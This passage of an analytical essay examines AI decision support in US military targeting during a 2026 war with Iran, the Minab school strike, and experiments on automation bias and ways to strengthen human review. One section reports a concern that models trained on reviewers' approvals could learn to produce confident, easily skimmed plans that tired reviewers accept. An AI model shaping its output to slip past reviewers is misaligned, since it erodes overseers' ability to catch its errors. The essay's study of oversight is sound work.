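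These figures do not show how many of the targets Maven found or how long each approval took. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, but that assumes one officer approved every target in turn on the day of the strike. If five officers had instead spent ten hours a day on the list for the 20 days before the war, they would have had 1,000 hours in total, or one hour per target, and the pace of the strikes would have been the same.

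Kahn and colleagues say that Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. This is the closest public figure to a time per decision, but it doesn't include how long commanders spend considering the information.

### What the language models did

Maven's users can ask an LLM about documents, build AI agents and request courses of action. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quotes an anonymous official who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and LLMs made it another five times faster. That would be a combined 50-fold gain, but nobody has published the measurements behind these figures.

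It is unclear which models Central Command relied on. CSIS names only Anthropic's Claude as the LLM in Maven. Common Dreams quotes Stanley's declaration, which credits a version of xAI's Grok with enabling the strikes on 2,000 targets. Central Command could have used both, since Palantir says its software works with many models. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes further than CSIS, saying Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS's wording is safer, because helping to strike a target may mean only summarising a report about it.

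Breaking Defense obtained figures showing that Maven's peak daily token use rose by 4,425 per cent, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens a day. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, which would average 250,000 tokens each, about as many as a heavy civilian AI user might consume in a day. The Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran of what this use produced, although a spokesperson said that Maven can summarise intelligence reports and draft possible COAs. LLM use was clearly heavy during the war, but its contribution to any particular strike is unknown.

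### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators wrote that the strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the missile was a Tomahawk.

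The school had once shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target database did not reflect the change. The Times' sources, quoted by Futurism, said that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

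There were at least two warnings. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The platform that officers use to develop targets also carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen says that senior commanders bypassed such warnings before approving strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

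More time for review would have helped with only one of these warnings, the alerts, which were where the people developing the target could act on them. A commander could have studied the target file for an hour without finding the analyst's note, because it was in another system.

Few official findings are public. An officer from outside Central Command led an independent inquiry and submitted its findings to the command in April, but the command had not released them by July, when the senators demanded the full investigation. A US official told Cohen that the release was delayed because the matter needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Central Command had also not ordered the full intelligence review that usually follows a noteworthy strike. The official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

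PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) relayed another account of the inquiry in September, but PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and an unreliable source on an enemy's conduct.

### Whether AI, old data or people were at fault

Old data is the best-supported cause because the main accounts agree on it. The New Arab infers from the satellite images that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago. If so, the original classification predates Project Maven, and no Maven model could have made it.

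People also failed to check the data, if CNN's anonymous sources are right. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign also blamed humans rather than AI. In CNN's account, commanders set aside a correct warning from the software, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. The result resembles that of algorithm aversion, though the reported motive was haste rather than distrust of the software.

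No public evidence shows that an AI model chose the school. The Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but their findings are not public. They may not be able to answer that question. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

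Critics argue that AI may be partly to blame even if no model made a mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) contends that AI fed faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and scale and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* summarises a similar analysis, which blames the combination of old data, a highly accelerated process and too little human review.

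This argument fits the report that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Suppose analysts have time to re-check 300 database entries before a war. If the command can strike only 100 targets on the first day, the analysts can check them all. If software lets it strike 1,000, 700 will go unchecked, and the commander must decide how many of those to strike.

Outdated data has also led to targeting errors in much slower campaigns. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Target databases still listed the embassy at its old address, and no AI system was involved.

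Under the law of war, the cause matters less than whether the people who planned and approved the strike did everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows they did not. A commander who knew of the alerts and had time to order a new photograph would struggle to claim that checking was not feasible. Central Command has not released the evidence needed to determine whether any commander was in that position.

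### Fast approval and rubber-stamping

An approval can be quick and still careful. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools, people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, if software did all the gathering, a 100-minute job would take three minutes and include as much analysis as before. But people might miss details they would have noticed while searching for the data themselves, such as the age of a photograph.

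Evidence of rubber-stamping has to show what reviewers did during the review, such as approving targets without opening the files or never rejecting one in weeks of work. The reported decision to bypass the alerts is evidence of this kind, and it would be just as serious if the commanders had taken a week to make it. However, it concerns some of the targets at the start of the war and does not show how officers reviewed the rest of the 13,000.

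The same distinction is central to the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* report, consider the account of approvals in seconds "likely incorrect" and attribute the results to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. If the first account is right, the fact that officers checked so little is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 20 seconds. Reviewers may have followed their rules carefully if the later account is right, and commanders would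 then be at fault for accepting too much uncertainty. Human Rights Watch says in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

American officials defend the faster process on grounds of speed and accuracy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and listed targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Stanley argues that people and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that a team in which the machine processes data and a person applies context and legal judgement would make far fewer. That is plausible, but the Pentagon has not published error rates for such teams in Iran.

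Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the military used to leave a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. This is a good argument for the software, since information can't help protect a school if nobody reads it. The 2019 note on Minab is an example of such information, though in that case an analyst had done the work and the systems failed to pass it on.

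David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the process of striking targets from AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which is much the same standard as in Directive 3000.09. Maven meets that standard if a person makes each decision to strike.

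On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were probably speaking at that day's hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions, but no serving officials. The witnesses could explain why approval might be only a formality, but the records that would show how often this happened are at Central Command.

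### Agents that propose new targets

The next step in the same workflow is for AI agents to suggest targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on such a tool on 28 June and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. Maven already ranks weapons for a target that someone has selected. The new tool is meant to propose additional targets, which affects the plan more deeply than ranking weapons does.

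Suppose a missile launcher drives away while an aircraft is on its way to destroy it. A commander could ask AI agents for another target within the aircraft's range, and they might offer five almost immediately. That speed could be very useful, because the aircraft has limited fuel and staff might need half an hour to search their files. But the slower search would also give an analyst a chance to check when anyone last looked at each site.

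The goal of presenting options "within seconds" does not require the commander to choose as quickly. But if one of the five options is a naval building that became a school years ago, the commander will see five plausible targets and an aircraft running low on fuel. Taking a few more minutes to think will reveal the mistake only if somebody uses that time to get a recent photograph.

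## Experiments on whether people follow wrong machine advice

A commander who picks the former naval building from the list of five targets has followed wrong machine advice. It is hard to count how often this happens in a war, because a headquarters may never learn which of the recommendations it accepted were wrong. Experimenters decide beforehand which advice will be wrong, so they can count how often people follow it. Their evidence mostly concerns small tactical tasks that take seconds, so applying it to a plan requires care.

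### Four outcomes and two error rates

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. That gives four outcomes, which Kahn and colleagues label roughly as follows:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

People have died both when crews relied too much on automated systems and when they rejected correct output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and crews were working under a practice that favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat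 system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are different errors and need separate rates. The rate of automation bias is the share of wrong advice that people followed, and the rate of algorithm aversion is the share of right advice that they rejected.

Suppose a planning tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two officers review all of them, and each accepts 40.

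| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Automation bias rate | Algorithm aversion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer A | 24 | 16 | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Officer B | 38 | 2 | 40% | 10% | 52.5% |

Both officers reject most of the tool's recommendations and so look sceptical, but Officer A has accepted four-fifths of the wrong ones. This could happen if the wrong recommendations were also the attractive ones, such as a fast river crossing offered to an officer who is short of time. A headquarters that recorded only how often its officers accept the tool's advice would see no difference between the two.

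An officer who already favoured the main bridge may accept a recommendation to use it without being influenced by the advice. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then give the advice, and count how often people switch. This isolates the influence of the advice fairly well, but it misses the harm that advice does when it confirms a mistake somebody was about to notice.

### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to switch

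Horowitz and Kahn used this method with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, several of its allies, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it.

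After participants gave a first answer, a supposed team member offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomised whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

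How often participants switched in response to an AI's advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. In the raw data, the peak is close to the average participant's score on the index.

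Horowitz and Kahn explain the hump as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their account, someone who knows nothing about AI is wary of it, a beginner is impressed by it, and an expert knows where it tends to fail.

The explanation is plausible, but the graph shows switching after any AI advice, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure automation bias. Experts who switched less might have rejected more wrong advice, more right advice, or both. Better evidence comes from the participants who had done poorly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches corrected a mistake, while the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of switches corrected a mistake.

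The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was around 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

A more basic problem is that most participants were bad at the task. They identified an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft correctly, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice that is right half the time, so it seems harsh to call this a bias. It is worrying when a person can see the right answer and gives it up. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

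### West Point cadets against civilians of the same age

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

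In each round, a participant faced one of nine conditions. In eight of them, the adviser was human or AI, well tested or still in testing, and right or wrong. In the ninth, the participant got no advice and no chance to change the answer.

Cadets switched at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 11.6 per cent for the civilians. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the civilians' rates barely differed (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference to the cadets (6.1 and 6.5 per cent).

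Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the adviser is. The cadets did react sensibly to what they had been told. But because the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about as often as the other one, which the cadets could not have known. The experiment therefore shows that cadets respond to a claim of reliability, but not that they can recognise a reliable adviser. In a headquarters, the description of a tool's testing may come from the company that sells it, and officers who trusted it as the cadets did would be easy to mislead.

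The paper contains several other pairs of figures, which are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching rate used to compare the conditions | 0.116 | 0.065 |
| Switching rate in the summary of the data | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

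The summary switching rates, 0.23 for civilians and 0.14 for cadets, cover all rounds in which participants received advice. The lower pair supposedly averages over the conditions, including the one without advice, in which nobody could switch. Adding those rounds would reduce the cadets' rate only to about 0.12, not 0.065, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the rest of the gap. Cadets switched considerably less than civilians on either measure, but neither rate measures how often people accepted wrong advice, since a switch can also correct a mistake.

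The researchers looked at the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Civilians followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 per cent) and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent).

These percentages probably understate the problem, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, right or wrong, which is close to the total of 516. If the advice was wrong in half of those 516 rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258, or 7.8 per cent.

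A further analysis in the paper supports this reading. It covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The estimated automation bias rate was 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets, which means that cadets accepted about one piece of wrong advice in twelve. The 95 per cent confidence interval for cadets is wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, because the estimate rests on about 20 mistakes.

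The paper's result on algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. For the cadets, that is 229 rounds. If only about 258 rounds had correct advice, the cadets rejected almost nine-tenths of it, which is hard to believe given how sensible their other choices were. It is more likely that the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, so a cadet who kept an answer that was already correct was recorded as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer.

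### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest, but say they cannot prove, that military education and training in AI helped the cadets. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more enthusiastic about it, but they were also warier of its dangers and more doubtful of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing.

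But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which would leave them less in need of advice. They got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets' advantage remained in the analysis that adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill, so some of the difference could still come from skill. The cadets were also mostly men and attended one American academy, while the civilians were mostly women and came from nine countries.

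The comparison is also difficult because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues defend it by arguing that the task requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. But the nine-country study found that switching depends on people's background in AI. Young civilians in 2025 might therefore have behaved differently from those in 2022, and a new civilian sample would have shown whether they did.

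The experiment is good evidence that the cadets in the study resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did, but much weaker evidence that training was the reason.

### Serving officers' trust in AI

The main surveys of serving officers measure how much trust they report. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and some will become generals and admirals. They read descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army had adopted in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features in the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and independence from human control, to estimate how much each affected their trust.

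On a scale from zero to one, trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. It rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for the highest precision, and fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation increased trust, but trust did not depend on whether an adversary such as China had adopted the same technology. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

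Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, partly because senior officers must connect tactics with strategy and probably judge AI by similar criteria at every level. That may be true, but the officers rated a battlefield technology for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. They did not receive a machine's advice on whether to escalate a crisis or end a war. Lushenko suggests that other researchers could add such scenarios.

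People do not always act on their doubts, so the study's trust ratings can't rebut the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, although the study is also supposed to count against it. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warns that officers may approve technologies they distrust and calls this a serious problem. If they do, a sceptical commander may still approve a bad plan.

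*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to measuring decisions. It used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

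The sample is large and consists of military personnel, so the study is important evidence against the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But it compares two sources of advice, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account describes a test of right advice against wrong. Suppose participants approved 80 per cent of strikes proposed by officers and 70 per cent of those proposed by the system. They would appear averse to the algorithm, yet the 70 per cent could include every mistaken target the system proposed. The study shows that people did not defer to the machine more than to a human, but not how often they would have caught either one's mistakes.

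### From identifying aircraft to reviewing plans

No published experiment seems to have given officers whole plans containing known errors and counted how many they caught. The Marine exercises that Chapa and Cantu studied covered the whole planning process, but without planted errors. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, war-game participants at the Army's staff college who used AI identified substantially more risks and branches (alternative ways for a plan to continue). That doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false risk or a missing one.

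Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Reassuring results call for the same caution, because judging an aircraft differs from judging a plan in several ways.

Drinkall, citing earlier research on automation, writes that time pressure, mental workload and high stakes all strengthen automation bias. Planners with two days should therefore be less prone to it than a person with seven seconds, unless they have only ten minutes for each annex. The effect of high stakes is less clear, since the Israeli participants became more wary of the software when more civilians were at risk.

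A plan is also much harder to check than an aircraft's identity. Each aircraft had a correct identification, which participants in the easier rounds could find by comparing the picture with a guide, but no such guide exists for the best way to defend a group of islands. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. This suggests that people rely more on advice when they cannot verify it, and someone reviewing a campaign plan usually cannot. The Marine students mostly used the LLM outside their own specialism, which is consistent with this.

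Researchers could still test the parts of a plan that have right answers. They might insert an error, such as routing tanks over a bridge that cannot carry them or requiring more fuel than is in stock, and count how many officers object. This method could not score a decision about how much risk to accept.

The aircraft experiments tested only one form of automation bias. Participants always answered before seeing any advice and then had to respond to it, so the experiments could not test whether people overlook something when the machine raises no alert. That failure may be more common in planning, because models' drafts tend to omit things more often than they make false statements.

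Participants also worked alone. In a staff, the engineer may catch an error the operations officer missed, but each may just as easily assume that the other has checked. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust an AI system because they see others trusting it, and that leaders set the habits of their subordinates. A colonel who praises the tool at the morning briefing might therefore weaken review more than anything the tool displays. Kahn and colleagues think experiments with teams could test a related danger, that procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

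Cadets also differ from commanders. A general with 30 years' service has seen many plans fail and may recognise a bad one quickly, but relies more than a cadet does on summaries prepared by others. Kahn and colleagues would like to repeat the study with mid- and late-career officers. For now, the evidence on how senior officers respond to wrong machine plans is mainly anecdotal, such as the account of the War College team that stuck to one of these plans for half an hour.

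Finally, the adviser in these experiments gave a one-word identification and a sentence about its testing, whereas an LLM can produce three pages of reasons for a bad COA. Those pages might make the COA more persuasive, or give a careful reader more chances to find the flaw. The figure of one mistake in twelve is therefore not an estimate of how often a planning staff will accept bad advice, which could be higher or lower.

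### Why a more accurate tool can make reviewers less watchful

Experimenters usually make the advice wrong often so that they have enough mistakes to measure. A tool that a headquarters bought would presumably be right much more than half the time, and a tool's accuracy affects how people treat it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

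One likely reason is that checking a good tool seldom finds a mistake. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes checking each recommendation. If one in five is wrong, the officer finds a mistake every 50 minutes on average, and the work feels worthwhile. If one in 50 is wrong, the average wait is more than eight hours. After a week the officer may well start to skim, and on nearly every day skimming will seem safe. When a tool's accuracy varies, people find mistakes regularly, which reminds them to keep checking.

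Checking less is partly reasonable, because a better tool warrants more reliance. Whether the headquarters ends up with fewer bad plans depends on whether the errors fall faster than the reviewer's attention. The numbers in this table are invented to show how that works:

| Tool and reviewer | Bad plans per 100 drafted | Share the reviewer misses | Bad plans approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak tool, alert reviewer | 20 | 20% | 4 |
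| Better tool, inattentive reviewer | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Very good tool, inattentive reviewer | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

The better tool makes a quarter as many mistakes as the weak one, but the headquarters approves slightly more bad plans with it because the reviewer misses four and a half times as large a share of them. The headquarters is safest with the very good tool, though almost all of that safety comes from the tool. The reviewer stops 16 bad plans for every 100 reviewed with the weak tool, but only one for every 500 with the very good one. If the reviewer with the very good tool simply signed every plan, it would probably take months for anyone to notice.

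## Ways to make review more than a signature

A reviewer who seldom finds a mistake may also get worse at finding them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve one AI agent's request after another stop reading closely over a shift. Over months, they argue, these reviewers do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill to judge it. The paper also warns that training models on people's approvals could create a feedback loop, in which the models learn to write the confident, easily skimmed plans that tired reviewers accept.

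This position paper lists remedies but doesn't test them, and its evidence of lost skill comes largely from students, doctors and programmers. The best starting point for tests of such remedies is *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), which reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments were in healthcare and about half a dozen used defence tasks, such as managing uninhabited vehicles, but none had a military staff review a plan. The review's main finding is that people follow wrong advice less often when they put more effort into checking it, while explanations from the machine often don't help.

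### Writing down a judgement before seeing the machine's

During COA development, each planner could outline a preferred COA and the main reason for it before opening the tool's draft. The War College advises thinking first, and this step would have planners do so in writing.

The closest test comes from teacher training. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers in China, a third of whom worked without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose a teaching plan and a rationale. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. On those, participants who made their own choice before seeing the recommendation got both the plan and the rationale right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first.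 They also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often (25.8 against 46.8 per cent). When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

The benefit of judging first depends on how often the tool is wrong. By Yan's figures, it gains 16.2 percentage points when the advice is bad and loses one point when the advice is good. It breaks even when about 6 per cent of the advice is bad (0.06 × 16.2 ≈ 0.94 × 1). A staff with a very accurate tool might judge first only for choices where a mistake would be disastrous.

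A Spanish experiment is less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public to judge three criminal cases. The AI contradicted the testimony in one of them. In that case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were right before seeing the AI's assessment, but only 43.2 per cent were right afterwards, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent among those who saw the assessment first. A planner's first judgement may therefore need protection from the AI's influence. The chief of staff could collect the sketches and ask anyone who switches to the machine's COA to write down why.

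If six planners spend half an hour each on their sketches, they use three person-hours. That time is better spent early, because time pressure strengthened anchoring on the AI's answer in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology. The planners may also dislike the method. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting advice, including judging first, on a task about replacing ingredients in meals. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants preferred the explanations. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. People can also anchor on their own first judgement. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists and cardiologists sometimes clung to their first reading when the AI disagreed.

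### Checking key facts against another source

An officer can check the facts a plan depends on in a source other than the machine's draft. This is best done first during mission analysis, before another agent uses the facts, and again before the order goes out.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied 93 people who used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Romeo and Conti report that participants who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, and that telling people the system could err made them check more. Such a warning is easy to give. But participants chose how much to check, so those who checked more may have decided better partly because they were more careful people.

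Checking everything is rarely practical. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to review 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If an order contains 400 facts that each take three minutes to check, reviewers would need 20 hours to check them all, but only half an hour to check the ten that could reverse the choice of COA, such as the bridge's load limit and the fuel in stock.

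The second source also has to be independent. If the draft and the staff's map rely on the same old survey, both will include a bridge that has since collapsed, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

Fact-checking is less effective at catching omissions, and experience may not make up for that. In a study of 27 radiologists that Romeo and Conti review, less experienced radiologists more often accepted an AI's wrong, higher-risk rating of a mammogram, but errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience. The checker therefore needs a list of required facts that someone wrote without looking at the draft.

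### Showing sources and uncertainty

A tool can attach a source, a date and a level of confidence to each statement in an estimate. This would help most at handoffs, where the next officer otherwise can't tell a surveyed fact from a guess.

Explanations, unlike sources, can make people trust a machine more without making them better at spotting its errors. Suppose a tool recommends crossing at the main bridge and gives three paragraphs of reasons about speed, surprise and the enemy's positions. Every sentence may be true and make the recommendation look better supported, but none mentions that the bridge can't carry tanks. The reader is likely to take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence, and to examine the subjects the explanation covers rather than the one it omits. Reading three paragraphs also uses attention that could have gone into checking.

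Explanations may reduce the advantage of expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring questions, some with wrong AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a label, tutors followed its wrong suggestions 66 per cent of the time and the public 75.5 per cent. When it gave written reasoning instead, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easier to check. Romeo and Conti cite a maze-solving experiment with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions, apparently when they saved people work on a hard task. For the bridge, a link to the engineers' dated survey would make the answer easier to check than another paragraph of argument would. Someone still has to open the link. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people can treat the mere presence of citations as a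 sign of accuracy.

The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI advice in online shopping, cites an experiment in which a displayed confidence score helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. But in another study that Romeo and Conti review, feedback meant to improve such matching did not help 160 students who managed simulated uninhabited vehicles. A score of 80 per cent is informative only if about 80 per cent of the statements given that score prove correct. A headquarters could test this for travel times, which it observes every day, but could hardly do so for a campaign's chance of success. Most of the work falls to the software's developers, who have to keep each source attached as agents summarise one another's work.

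### Having someone argue against the plan

A red team looks for ways a plan could fail. It would work during course-of-action analysis, while the staff can still change the plan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval, so the red team should not answer to an officer who needs that approval to meet a deadline.

Researchers do not seem to have tested what happens when a second team or AI model challenges a machine's military plan. In the closest experiment, people questioned an AI's plans themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people in Britain and the United States an AI's plans and drafts for five office writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, some participants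 had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to imagine its most important step failing, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

Those who looked for an assumption accepted the fewest flawed plans, but they did significantly better only than the group that imagined a failure, not than the people who just clicked. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for an assumption cut the odds of an accurate verdict by more than half compared with clicking. The experiment is therefore weak support for any of these exercises. Participants also considered imagining a failure more helpful, although it did not work better, so a staff shouldn't judge a red team by how useful its meetings feel.

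Three officers who spend four hours challenging a plan use 12 person-hours, and the planners need more time to respond. Using a second AI model takes less staff time, but it may miss the same problems as the first. It could also lead a staff to abandon a good plan. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, measured how often people kept a correct answer when an AI wrongly disagreed. Anyone who tests an AI critic should use the same measure.

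### Logging changes and rejections

A log can record who changed a draft, what they rejected and why, at every handoff and approval point. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes reports after each operation on where AI helped or failed, and independent boards to investigate failures. Both the reports and the boards would need such records. Mitchell and colleagues would also look for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

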